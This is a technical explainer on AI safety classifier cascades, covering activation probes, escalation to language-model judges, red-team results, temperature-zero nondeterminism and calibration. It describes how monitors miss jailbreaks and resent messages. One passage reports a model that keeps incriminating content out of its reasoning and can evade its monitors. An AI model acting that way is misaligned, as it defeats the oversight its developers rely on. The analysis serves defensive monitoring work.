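The third system was a cascade. Its second stage was a new exchange classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and its first stage was a model about a third as expensive, which escalated about 10% of traffic. Under the cost formula given earlier, with the price of the second stage set to 1, the average cost per exchange is

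1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 77% of that, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report. This limited how much money the cascade could save. Even if the first stage had escalated nothing, the system would still have cost a third as much as running the larger classifier on everything.

The cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but less than half of that reduction came from cascading. The updated second stage, with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, used a third as much compute by itself, and cascading reduced compute by a further factor of 1.8.

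Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five worked on all eight questions. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a good reason to treat "no universal jailbreak found", both for this system and for its successor, as a result about a particular group of attackers with limited time.

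### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Since the first stage used most of the remaining compute, the obvious next step was to replace it with a probe. Training the probe was difficult because it has to give a score after every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would treat the paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to score it at 50%.

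Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting each token's contribution to the training error in proportion to exp(z), where z is the token's logit. A token with a logit of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −4. Training therefore barely penalizes a probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but heavily penalizes it for giving a confidently high score anywhere in a harmless one. The heavy penalty is appropriate because a single flag ends the reply in live use.

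The other change was to smooth the scores. The team averaged the logits over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose that one token has a freak logit of 12 while the 15 before it are at −4. The average is (12 − 60) / 16 = −3, so the probe still treats the text as harmless. If 16 tokens in a row have a logit of 2, the average is 2 as well. Smoothing thus removes isolated spikes but keeps a signal that persists. In live use, the team replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average and requires storing only one number. (Smoothing scores across the turns of a conversation uses similar arithmetic but raises separate problems.)

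The team tested the probe on about 7,000 attempted attacks from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, which did better than the small first-stage model and almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. Probes that lacked the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers did worse, as did probes with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens.

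These results make all the classifiers look somewhat better than they are, because the team counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had come out. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, although the refusal rates on WildChat were equal. If the probe could stop replies by itself, it would probably annoy many people with legitimate questions about chemistry or biology. Because it is a first stage that can only escalate, its false alarms mostly just add some computing.

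### Why the probe and the classifier work better together

In the worked example at the start, the second stage's verdict replaced that of the first. Anthropic's final design instead keeps the probe's score and averages it with the classifier's:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the probe's logit is 2 (88%) and the classifier's is −3 (5%). The final logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. If the classifier alone made the final decision, it would easily clear this exchange, but under the weighted rule the result is borderline and depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

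Averaging the two scores helps only to the extent that they are wrong on different inputs. If two classifiers have random errors with equal variance and correlation ρ, the error variance of their average score is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either score alone. This is a reduction of 5% at a correlation of 0.9 and 25% at 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly the classifiers ranked the attempted attacks. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings did with each other. Averaging the two external classifiers brought a modest gain. Averaging the less correlated pair, the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier, gave the lowest attack success rate of all and used less compute. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks it used for the comparison, which would normally exaggerate the gain. Equal weights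 did nearly as well, so the exaggeration is probably small.

The probe and the external classifier learned from essentially the same exchanges, so different training examples cannot explain why their errors differ. A more likely reason is that they work from different inputs. The external classifier processes the text from scratch, whereas the probe uses the representation that the protected model built while answering. Correlated errors can badly hurt any cascade, so two stages that use different information may be a better choice than two language models of different sizes.

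### The production system

Anthropic's production system first runs the probe on every exchange while Claude is writing. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system decides whether to flag the exchange based on the weighted average of the two scores. The probe can't flag an exchange alone, however high its score.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system for a month as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live conversations without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what it received.

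The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to the pair of separate classifiers.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
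| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Two changes account for the drop in compute from 27.8 to 3.5 units. In the two-stage cascade, the first stage used about 21.4 units, and the second stage used the other 6.4 on 10% of traffic. The probe reduces the 21.4 units to almost nothing. Running the second stage on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% reduces the 6.4 units to 3.5, which is the production system's total. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

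The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. But if the production system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, they would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is little evidence of an improvement over that cascade. Even if it were as vulnerable as the original pair of classifiers, they would have found only 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

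The comparison is more convincing when the three newer systems are pooled, since together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older design. Along the way, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions and gave participants sample questions and the grading criteria, which should have made their work easier. So the exchange classifier probably did improve robustness, and the two cascades seem to have kept that improvement with much less computation. The probe added robustness of its own on the stored attacks, but it's unclear whether it added any in live red-teaming.

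Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is true relative to the 0.38% of the original 2025 system. But a later version of that original system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the production one. The production system would refuse about 500 exchanges per million, and the two-stage cascade about 360. The figures come from different periods, so the gap may not be real, but there is no sign that the probe reduced refusals.

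Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are probably close in practice. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attack and the system caught every one, four out of five flags would still be false. Neither source reports how many flagged exchanges were real attacks, so the PPV in deployment is unknown.

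### Google's cascade

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, also published in January 2026, uses the two-threshold rule described at the beginning. The probe alone decides the clear cases, and only uncertain ones go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model instructed to detect cyberattack requests. If the probe confidently flags a harmless message, no later stage corrects the error, whereas the second stage in Anthropic's design could. The two systems also examine different text. Google's probe scores what the user sends, and the study did not test whether it could stop a reply partway through.

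On the test data, the cascade outperformed both the probe alone and Flash alone when it sent 8% of prompts to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The two figures probably describe different settings, since sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless those prompts were unusually short. Sending more prompts to Flash than the best setting requires made the results worse, and replacing Flash with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro did not help at any budget.

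The size of the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04%, against 2.64% for the probe the team selected, and the confidence intervals of most settings overlap. The saving is much better established, because a probe that runs at less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's cost only has to be nearly as accurate to be useful.

The probe and Flash again made different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that a language model had newly disguised, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The results on known jailbreaks fit that argument, but the results on newly disguised attacks do not. The comparison is loose because Google's probes read one layer and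 Anthropic's read all of them, but I do not expect reading internal activations to protect against disguised attacks in general.

### Long prompts and long conversations

The main technical problem for Kramár and colleagues was handling long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and training probes on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team therefore wanted a probe they could train on short prompts that would still work on long ones.

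The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, which fails when the harmful part is small. If a million-token prompt contains 100 harmful tokens with a logit of 5 and the rest have a logit of −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution, but, as with parallel checks, every additional position adds another chance of a false alarm. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a spuriously high score, 63% of harmless million-token prompts would contain at least one.

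As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, with learned weights that favour the most informative tokens, and then takes the highest average. Anthropic addresses the same problem in a similar way, by smoothing scores over 16 tokens and raising a flag if any smoothed score is too high.

The table shows how several classifiers performed on long prompts and multi-turn conversations. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but averages over the entire prompt.

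| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
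| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

On long prompts, the selected probe did about as well as Flash, despite not being trained on long prompts. The linear probe with a moving average, which combines scores in a similar way to Anthropic's probe, raised far too many false alarms. This does not show that Anthropic's probe would do the same, because Kramár and colleagues did not test a probe that reads every layer and uses the smoothing and unequal weights in training as well, as Anthropic's does.

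Conversations were harder to classify. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began innocently or ambiguously and became malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them, twice the share that Flash missed, even though the probe's training data included such conversations. Flash wrongly flagged more of the harmless conversations, but the published percentages imply that there were only 61 of these, of which Flash flagged 12 and the probe flagged 7.

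One possible reason is that a probe that searches for the worst ten tokens is better suited to a prompt with a hidden harmful passage than to a conversation whose turns are harmful only in combination. The activations on a late token can in principle reflect the whole conversation up to that point, but the miss rate suggests that the probe picks up only part of this. The probe would probably do worse on a user like the man with the lease and the savings account, whose messages contain no alarming passage, though none of these studies tested such a case.

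Kramár and colleagues say that multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remain unsolved. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite work arguing that this may be impossible. Google has nevertheless deployed probes based on this research in Gemini products. This seems reasonable because the probes require so little computation, as long as they are not the only defence.

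### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's biology monitor also has two stages, but the first checks whether a text concerns biology rather than whether it shows signs of danger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the version that protects ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. In this version, a fast classifier passes any text about biology to a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. The reasoning model decides whether the content falls into a prohibited category, such as help with building a biological weapon. The monitor checks all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to external tools and the final output.

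OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. In a test on data meant to resemble production traffic, the classifier had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a PPV of 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it escalated was not about biology. The reasoning model had a sensitivity of 83.8% and a PPV of 64.7% on a deliberately difficult set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. Multiplying the two sensitivities gives 80%, but that is not an estimate for live traffic, because the reasoning model's test was harder than normal use and the topic classifier's test measured how well it recognises ordinary biology rather than disguised biology.

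A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so a small model can detect it reliably. However, every student who asks about cell division triggers the check that requires more computation. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same contrast between a topic filter and their own first stage, which targets jailbreak attempts directly. A topic filter would also be poorly suited to detecting suicide risk, since someone in danger may be writing about a lease or a dog.

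### Relying on what happens inside the model

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours, found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which bypassed some but not all of the defences. It considered monitoring the agent's reasoning more robust than checking only the final output, because a monitor can take the model's intent into account. It also warned that relying so heavily on this monitoring could make it a single point of failure.

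That concern has since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers push it to. OpenAI still runs classifiers around the model in production. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey takes this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations directly, since a monitor that reads only the text may miss more and more.

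Anthropic already runs monitors of this kind in production, but in December 2026 Lindsey's team said it did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team was mainly referring to tools that translate a model's internal activity into text to catch misconduct by the model itself. Its assessment does not cover linear probes that detect dangerous requests, which have a narrower task and labelled examples to learn from.

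Still, the caution is relevant to how heavily a cascade relies on its probe. In Anthropic's production system, the probe clears about 94.5% of exchanges without sending them to the second stage. If it clears a harmful one, the only remaining safeguard is Claude's own training to refuse. An operator could rely less on the probe by also sending a small random sample of the cleared exchanges to the second stage. If that stage used as much compute as Anthropic's, sampling 1% of them would increase the cascade's total compute by about a sixth and give a running estimate of what the probe misses.

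## Why safety classifiers run at temperature zero, and what repeated runs show

The last stage of a cascade is often a language model that writes its verdict as text. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same message can get "unsafe" in one run and "safe" in the next. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and operators who want repeatable verdicts set it to zero. This removes most of the variation, but often not all. Several leading models no longer accept the setting.

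### How temperature changes a verdict

For every token it could write next, a language model computes a logit, a raw score like those of the probes described earlier. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the logits, so the top token gets more of the probability.

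Suppose a classifier must answer "unsafe" or "safe", and the logits for those answers are 2.0 and 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the chance of "unsafe" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.95), or 60%. At a temperature of 0.2, the logits become 10 and 8, and the chance rises to 88%. If p is the chance of "unsafe", two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Temperature | Chance of "unsafe" | Flip rate | Chance that two runs disagree |
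|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero. At that setting, software instead picks the token with the highest logit, which is known as greedy decoding. When the choice is between two one-word verdicts, this is equivalent to applying a 50% threshold to the model's probability at a temperature of 1. A message at 51% and one at 99% both get "unsafe", which is one reason to use the probability itself instead of the verdict.

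### Reasons for choosing zero

The simplest reason to run a classifier at temperature zero is equal treatment. If two people send the same words, one should not get a helpline number while the other gets nothing. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which is about software that advises students, adds that audits are unreliable if repeated runs on the same input ever give different answers. In a safety system, if an investigator reran a missed message after a suicide and the classifier flagged it, the investigator would not know whether the classifier had missed it by chance the first time or another part of the system had failed.

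Regression tests have a similar problem. Developers who edit a classifier's instructions rerun it on stored messages to see which verdicts change. If each of 1,000 stored messages had a flip rate of 2%, about 39 verdicts would differ between two runs of the unchanged classifier. The developers could not easily tell these differences from changes their edit caused.

Sampling also changes the effect of a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives each of 999,000 safe messages a 1% probability of being unsafe. Greedy decoding would flag none, but sampling at temperature 1 would flag about 9,990. Similarly, if the classifier writes a risk score from 0 to 100 and the operator flags anything above 70, a message that scores 65 in one run may score 75 in the next and be flagged.

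Finally, temperature zero makes it harder to get a different verdict by resending the same message. If a classifier flags a message in 88% of runs, someone who sends it five times has a 47% chance of getting it through at least once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) found the same weakness in chat models' own refusals. Among harmful requests that succeeded at least once, the median number of tries needed was about two.

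### Why the same text can still get different verdicts

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, even though it involves no random choice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of such additions for each token.

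Engineers at Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and every result was identical to the last bit. The company found that, contrary to a common theory, the order of additions during text generation does not depend on the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's cores finish.

The variation comes from other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same message can get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. The server would produce the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what everyone else sends.

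To measure the effect, the company prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens per answer. This produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving it as "New York City".

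The engineers then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new kernels were slower, though the team had not put much effort into optimising them. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the kernels and 42 with an improved version.

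A slowdown of that size is acceptable in a cascade because the language model runs on only a small share of messages. If the second stage needed 1.6 times as much compute in the worked example at the start, the average per message would rise from 6.1 units to about 9.2.

Rounding can reverse a verdict only when the top two logits are nearly equal. A gap of 0.4, as in the example above, is probably wide enough to prevent this, but a gap of 0.001 may not be. A classifier that writes 500 tokens of reasoning first has hundreds of chances to diverge, compared with one for a classifier that answers in a single word, and a single different token can change the rest of the reasoning.

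### How often safety verdicts change

Published figures are hard to compare because researchers count changes in verdict differently. If a classifier gives the minority verdict in 5% of runs on every message, its flip rate is 5%, but two runs would disagree on 9.5% of messages, and five runs would include at least one minority verdict on 23% of messages.

The most repeatable results come from Llama Guard 3, an open model that Meta trained for safety checks. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), who work at the chip company Qualcomm, ran it up to ten times on chatbot replies. At temperature zero, the share of replies judged harmful in all ten runs was the same as the share judged harmful in a single run. At temperature 1, the unanimous share was much lower, and in the worst case it fell from 86% to 32%. Llama Guard writes only a few tokens, and the team ran it on its own processors, so rounding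 had little chance to affect the verdicts.

General-purpose models are less stable. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), which tested systems including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, resubmitted each case twice, unchanged. The language-model judges changed their verdicts on 4.0% to 8.6% of the repeated cases, while Llama Guard 3 changed none on the task for which the study reports its result.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran 11 models at temperature zero and had them pick the safer of two chatbot replies, for 2,303 pairs on topics such as self-harm and misinformation. On a rerun, the models changed between 0% and 5.7% of their votes. GPT-4 Turbo changed the most (5.7%), followed by Llama 3 70B (4.2%) and GPT-4o (3.1%), and the other eight each changed less than 2%.

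Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that a changed vote may be harmless, since it may only mean that the two replies are about equally safe. That is fair when the aim is to rank chatbots. But in a live cascade, a changed vote on a borderline message can determine whether the user gets a crisis response or nothing.

Larsen's study is often relevant here, but it mainly measured whether chat models refused harmful requests, not how a classifier judged messages. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help.

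Some of the variation came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. For 154 requests, the model Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature zero, but the judge still gave mixed labels to 9 of those sets (5.8%). It did so for only 1 of 643 such sets from Llama 3.1. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of defences for models that accept images, likewise found that 3 to 7 of 100 safety verdicts changed even though the replies were identical.

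### How often other judgments change

The most direct comparison of temperatures comes from a study of answer quality, not safety. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers to each of 29 questions in ten categories. Each model judged every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature zero. The table shows the results beside Larsen's. Larsen's flip rates are averages over the four chat models, calculated from the published stability scores.

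| Study | Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, flip rate | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini, flip rate | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Larsen | Chat models' refusals, flip rate | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| Larsen | Chat models' refusals, any change in five runs | 19.4% | 7.8% |

The experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, which is another likely cause of the remaining flips at temperature zero that Yagubyan attributes to rounding and batching. Because the input was not always identical, a deterministic judge that always preferred the first answer would appear to flip about half the time. GPT-4.1-mini was unstable on only 7 of the 29 questions at temperature zero, but its flip rate on those seven averaged about 33%, which is high to attribute to rounding.

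Other studies of quality judgments still found considerable variation at temperature zero. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 as a judge on 500 prompts with the same answers and model version. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, although the total score moved by only about one point. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found variation of 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with rates of around 40% on close calls.

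Yorke's result matters when testing a safety classifier because sensitivity and PPV can look steady from one test to the next while many users get different verdicts. This happens because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

However, different text does not always mean a different verdict. In Larsen's tests at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 varied its wording for 82% of requests but changed its label for only 9%. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found that about 9% of replies in its main experiment differed because of rounding, with no measurable effect on safety scores. Such differences should not consistently make replies safer or more harmful, but they could still change the verdict on a borderline message.

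Flip rates over all live traffic should be lower than in these experiments, since most messages are obviously harmless. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality, and Larsen's requests were all harmful. But the language model in a cascade gets mainly the harder messages, so its flip rate is probably well above the average for all traffic. If only 1% of the second stage's 50,930 verdicts in the worked example changed on a rerun, that would affect about 509 messages, compared with 1,431 flagged in total.

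### Errors, rewording and added sentences

A classifier that gives the same output each time it sees a message will also make the same mistake each time. If the model assigns a message a 40% probability of being unsafe, greedy decoding will clear it every time. At a temperature of 1, a person in crisis who sent that message three times would have a 78% chance of being flagged at least once. This is an advantage of randomness, but an operator can get the same benefit more reliably by lowering the threshold for flagging.

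Stability is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, the JEV system changed its verdict on only 1.0% of repeated requests. It caught 79% of harmful requests, the same share as GPT-6 Astra, but wrongly stopped 27% of harmless ones, compared with 15% for Astra. The test included only 100 harmless requests, so that gap is uncertain.

Mistral's 8x7B, the only perfectly consistent model in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, shows the same problem. The researchers paired replies with copies that began with an apology for being unable to respond but were otherwise identical, so the right answer was a tie. Mistral's model favoured the copy with the apology by a net 40 percentage points, and GPT-4 Turbo did so by 97. An irrelevant sentence can therefore change a verdict, and rerunning a perfectly consistent model would not reveal the error because it would return the same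 verdict each time.

Rewording has a similar effect. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six safety classifiers on paraphrases. The label changed less than 1% of the time when the original text had a confidently safe score, but 24% to 83% of the time when the score was in the middle. Labels also changed for 36% to 75% of texts with confidently unsafe scores, which is the most worrying result because the paraphrase then goes unflagged. The round percentages for some models suggest that there were few texts with confidently unsafe scores.

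The wording of the classifier's instructions also affects its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly refused an illegal request. A DeepSeek model classified the refusal as unsafe, which seems plainly wrong, and gave the same verdict in three reruns. When the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the safety policy, the verdict changed to "safe". Across clear cases, rewriting the policy without changing its meaning raised the share of changed verdicts by about 3 to 4 percentage points for three models and by at least 6.5 for a Gemini model.

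Temperature zero is meant to give identical inputs identical verdicts, so it offers less when a system rechecks a conversation, because each new message creates a new input. Some verdicts should change. If the man with the lease and the savings account mentioned a job in another country, his risk score should fall, but it should stay about the same if he only wrote "thanks". Temperature doesn't affect whether the classifier can tell these cases apart. An operator has to test that by adding harmless messages to stored conversations and counting how many verdicts change.

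### Majority voting

The main alternative is to run the classifier several times and take the majority verdict. For a one-word verdict, this approximates greedy decoding but takes more computation. In the first example, where "unsafe" has a 60% chance, a majority of 11 runs would be "unsafe" only 75% of the time. Greedy decoding gives that verdict in a single run, apart from any effect of rounding.

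In Yagubyan's results, voting converged slowly on hard cases. At a temperature of 1, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took about three runs, and 95% took 11. For the less stable half of the questions, 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%. Larsen compared runs with the majority of five runs at the same temperature, using replies from Llama 3.1. One run at temperature zero agreed with that majority 98.7% of the time, while three runs at a temperature of 1 agreed 94.8%.

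Voting makes more sense when the classifier reasons before it answers. Suppose 55% of runs start by treating a message as a confession, and 60% of those end in "unsafe". The other 45% start by recognising a song lyric, and 10% of those end in "unsafe". Greedy decoding would treat the message as a confession and answer "unsafe", although only 37.5% of all runs end that way. A vote across several runs would usually give "safe", the model's more common conclusion, though not necessarily the right one.

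Running the second stage three times would raise the average computation in the worked example from 6.1 units to 16.3. Running it twice, and a third time only if the first two runs disagree, always gives the same majority as three runs. If the first two disagree on 5% of messages, this takes about 11.4 units on average. Voting, like using slower kernels, is practical in a cascade because the second stage runs on only some of the messages.

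Voting across runs won't correct an error that the model makes in most of them. A panel of different models can help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results from three models chosen partly for their opposing biases, but the panel still favoured replies with apologies and was still sensitive to the order of the replies.

### Which current models still accept the setting

Several providers have removed control over temperature from their newer models. The table shows what their official documentation allowed in 2026.

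| Model | Can the caller set temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Claude Sonnet 5 | No, any value but the default causes an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, the service ignores the value |
| DeepSeek's models | Yes |

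The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always run with reasoning, so they never accept the setting. Anthropic's *Migration guide* covers the newer Claude models and adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models either. AWS's *Request and Response* covers the two older Claude models, and DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* gives a default of 1.0.

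Google's approach carries the greatest risk of an unnoticed mistake. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores a custom temperature without returning an error. A team that upgrades a classifier from an older Gemini model could therefore believe it still runs at zero. Running the classifier repeatedly on a few hundred borderline messages after every upgrade would reveal any increase in the flip rate.

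Where the temperature setting is no longer available, providers suggest other controls. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends adjusting how much the model thinks or using a structured output format. Anthropic recommends prompting. A structured format can restrict the model's answer to "safe" or "unsafe", which prevents unreadable verdicts but does not determine which of the two the model picks. Clearer instructions may help more if they make borderline cases obvious. Some services also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat the response.

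An operator that needs exact repeatability can run an open model such as Llama Guard on its own servers, with batch-invariant kernels if the load varies. It can also use a classifier that doesn't sample, such as the logistic regression at Cerebral or a probe. Teams that prefer a leading commercial model can run it several times and combine the results by vote. The therapy chatbot Ash runs its judge four times.

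An operator can get some of the benefits of temperature zero without a deterministic model by storing each verdict with a fingerprint of the exact input and reusing it whenever the same input returns. Identical messages then get identical treatment, and people cannot get a new verdict by resending the same text, although changing one character would defeat this. For audits, a log of the input, the verdict and the model version is better evidence of what happened than a rerun, which can differ even at temperature zero.

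## Using the classifier's probability instead of its verdict

At temperature zero, a classifier gives the same verdict whether it assigned "unsafe" a probability of 51% or 99%. The difference matters in a cascade because a message at 51% probably needs a second check. The classifier computes this probability before it writes the verdict, so an operator with access to the probability can use it as a score.

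### Reading a score from the label token

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, gave a model the text to classify, followed by the start of an answer that lacked only the label. They then took the model's logits for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token and converted them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

The formula ignores all tokens except "safe" and "unsafe". If a model gives "unsafe" a 45% chance, "safe" 15% and everything else 40%, the score is 45/(45 + 15), or 75%. A remainder that large suggests that the model was about to write something other than a label, so there is little reason to trust the score.

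Nothing in this procedure is random, so the same text gets the same score each time, apart from small rounding differences. The operator gets the consistency of temperature zero and can still distinguish a score of 51% from one of 99%.

When a provider does not reveal logits, the usual substitute is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, which works much worse. Chegini and colleagues compared the two methods on QwQ-32B, with thresholds that flagged 1% of safe texts. Without reasoning, the token scores caught 30.6% of unsafe texts and the stated confidence caught 10.0%. Models tend to give the same few round numbers, so there may be no threshold that flags about 1% of safe texts.

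### What a cascade does with the score

The two-threshold rule escalates messages with middling scores, so it can't work with a bare verdict. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the thresholds follow from the costs of errors and of escalation, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, use illustrative costs of 100 for a missed attack, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a second check. Suppose that the second check is always right. For a message with probability p of being unsafe,

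- allowing it costs 100p on average,
- flagging it costs 1 − p,
- escalating it costs 0.5.

Escalating has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.005 and 0.5. Because the lower threshold is half a percent, the classifier must distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 2% risk, not just place messages on the correct side of 50%.

### Calibration error

Calibration is how closely a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts messages into bins by score and takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of unsafe messages. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of messages in its bin.

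Suppose a classifier scores 100 messages. It gives 60 of them a 5% chance of being unsafe, and 6 of the 60 (10%) are unsafe. It gives the other 40 a 95% chance, and 30 of them (75%) are unsafe. The gaps are 5 and 20 percentage points, so the calibration error is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percentage points.

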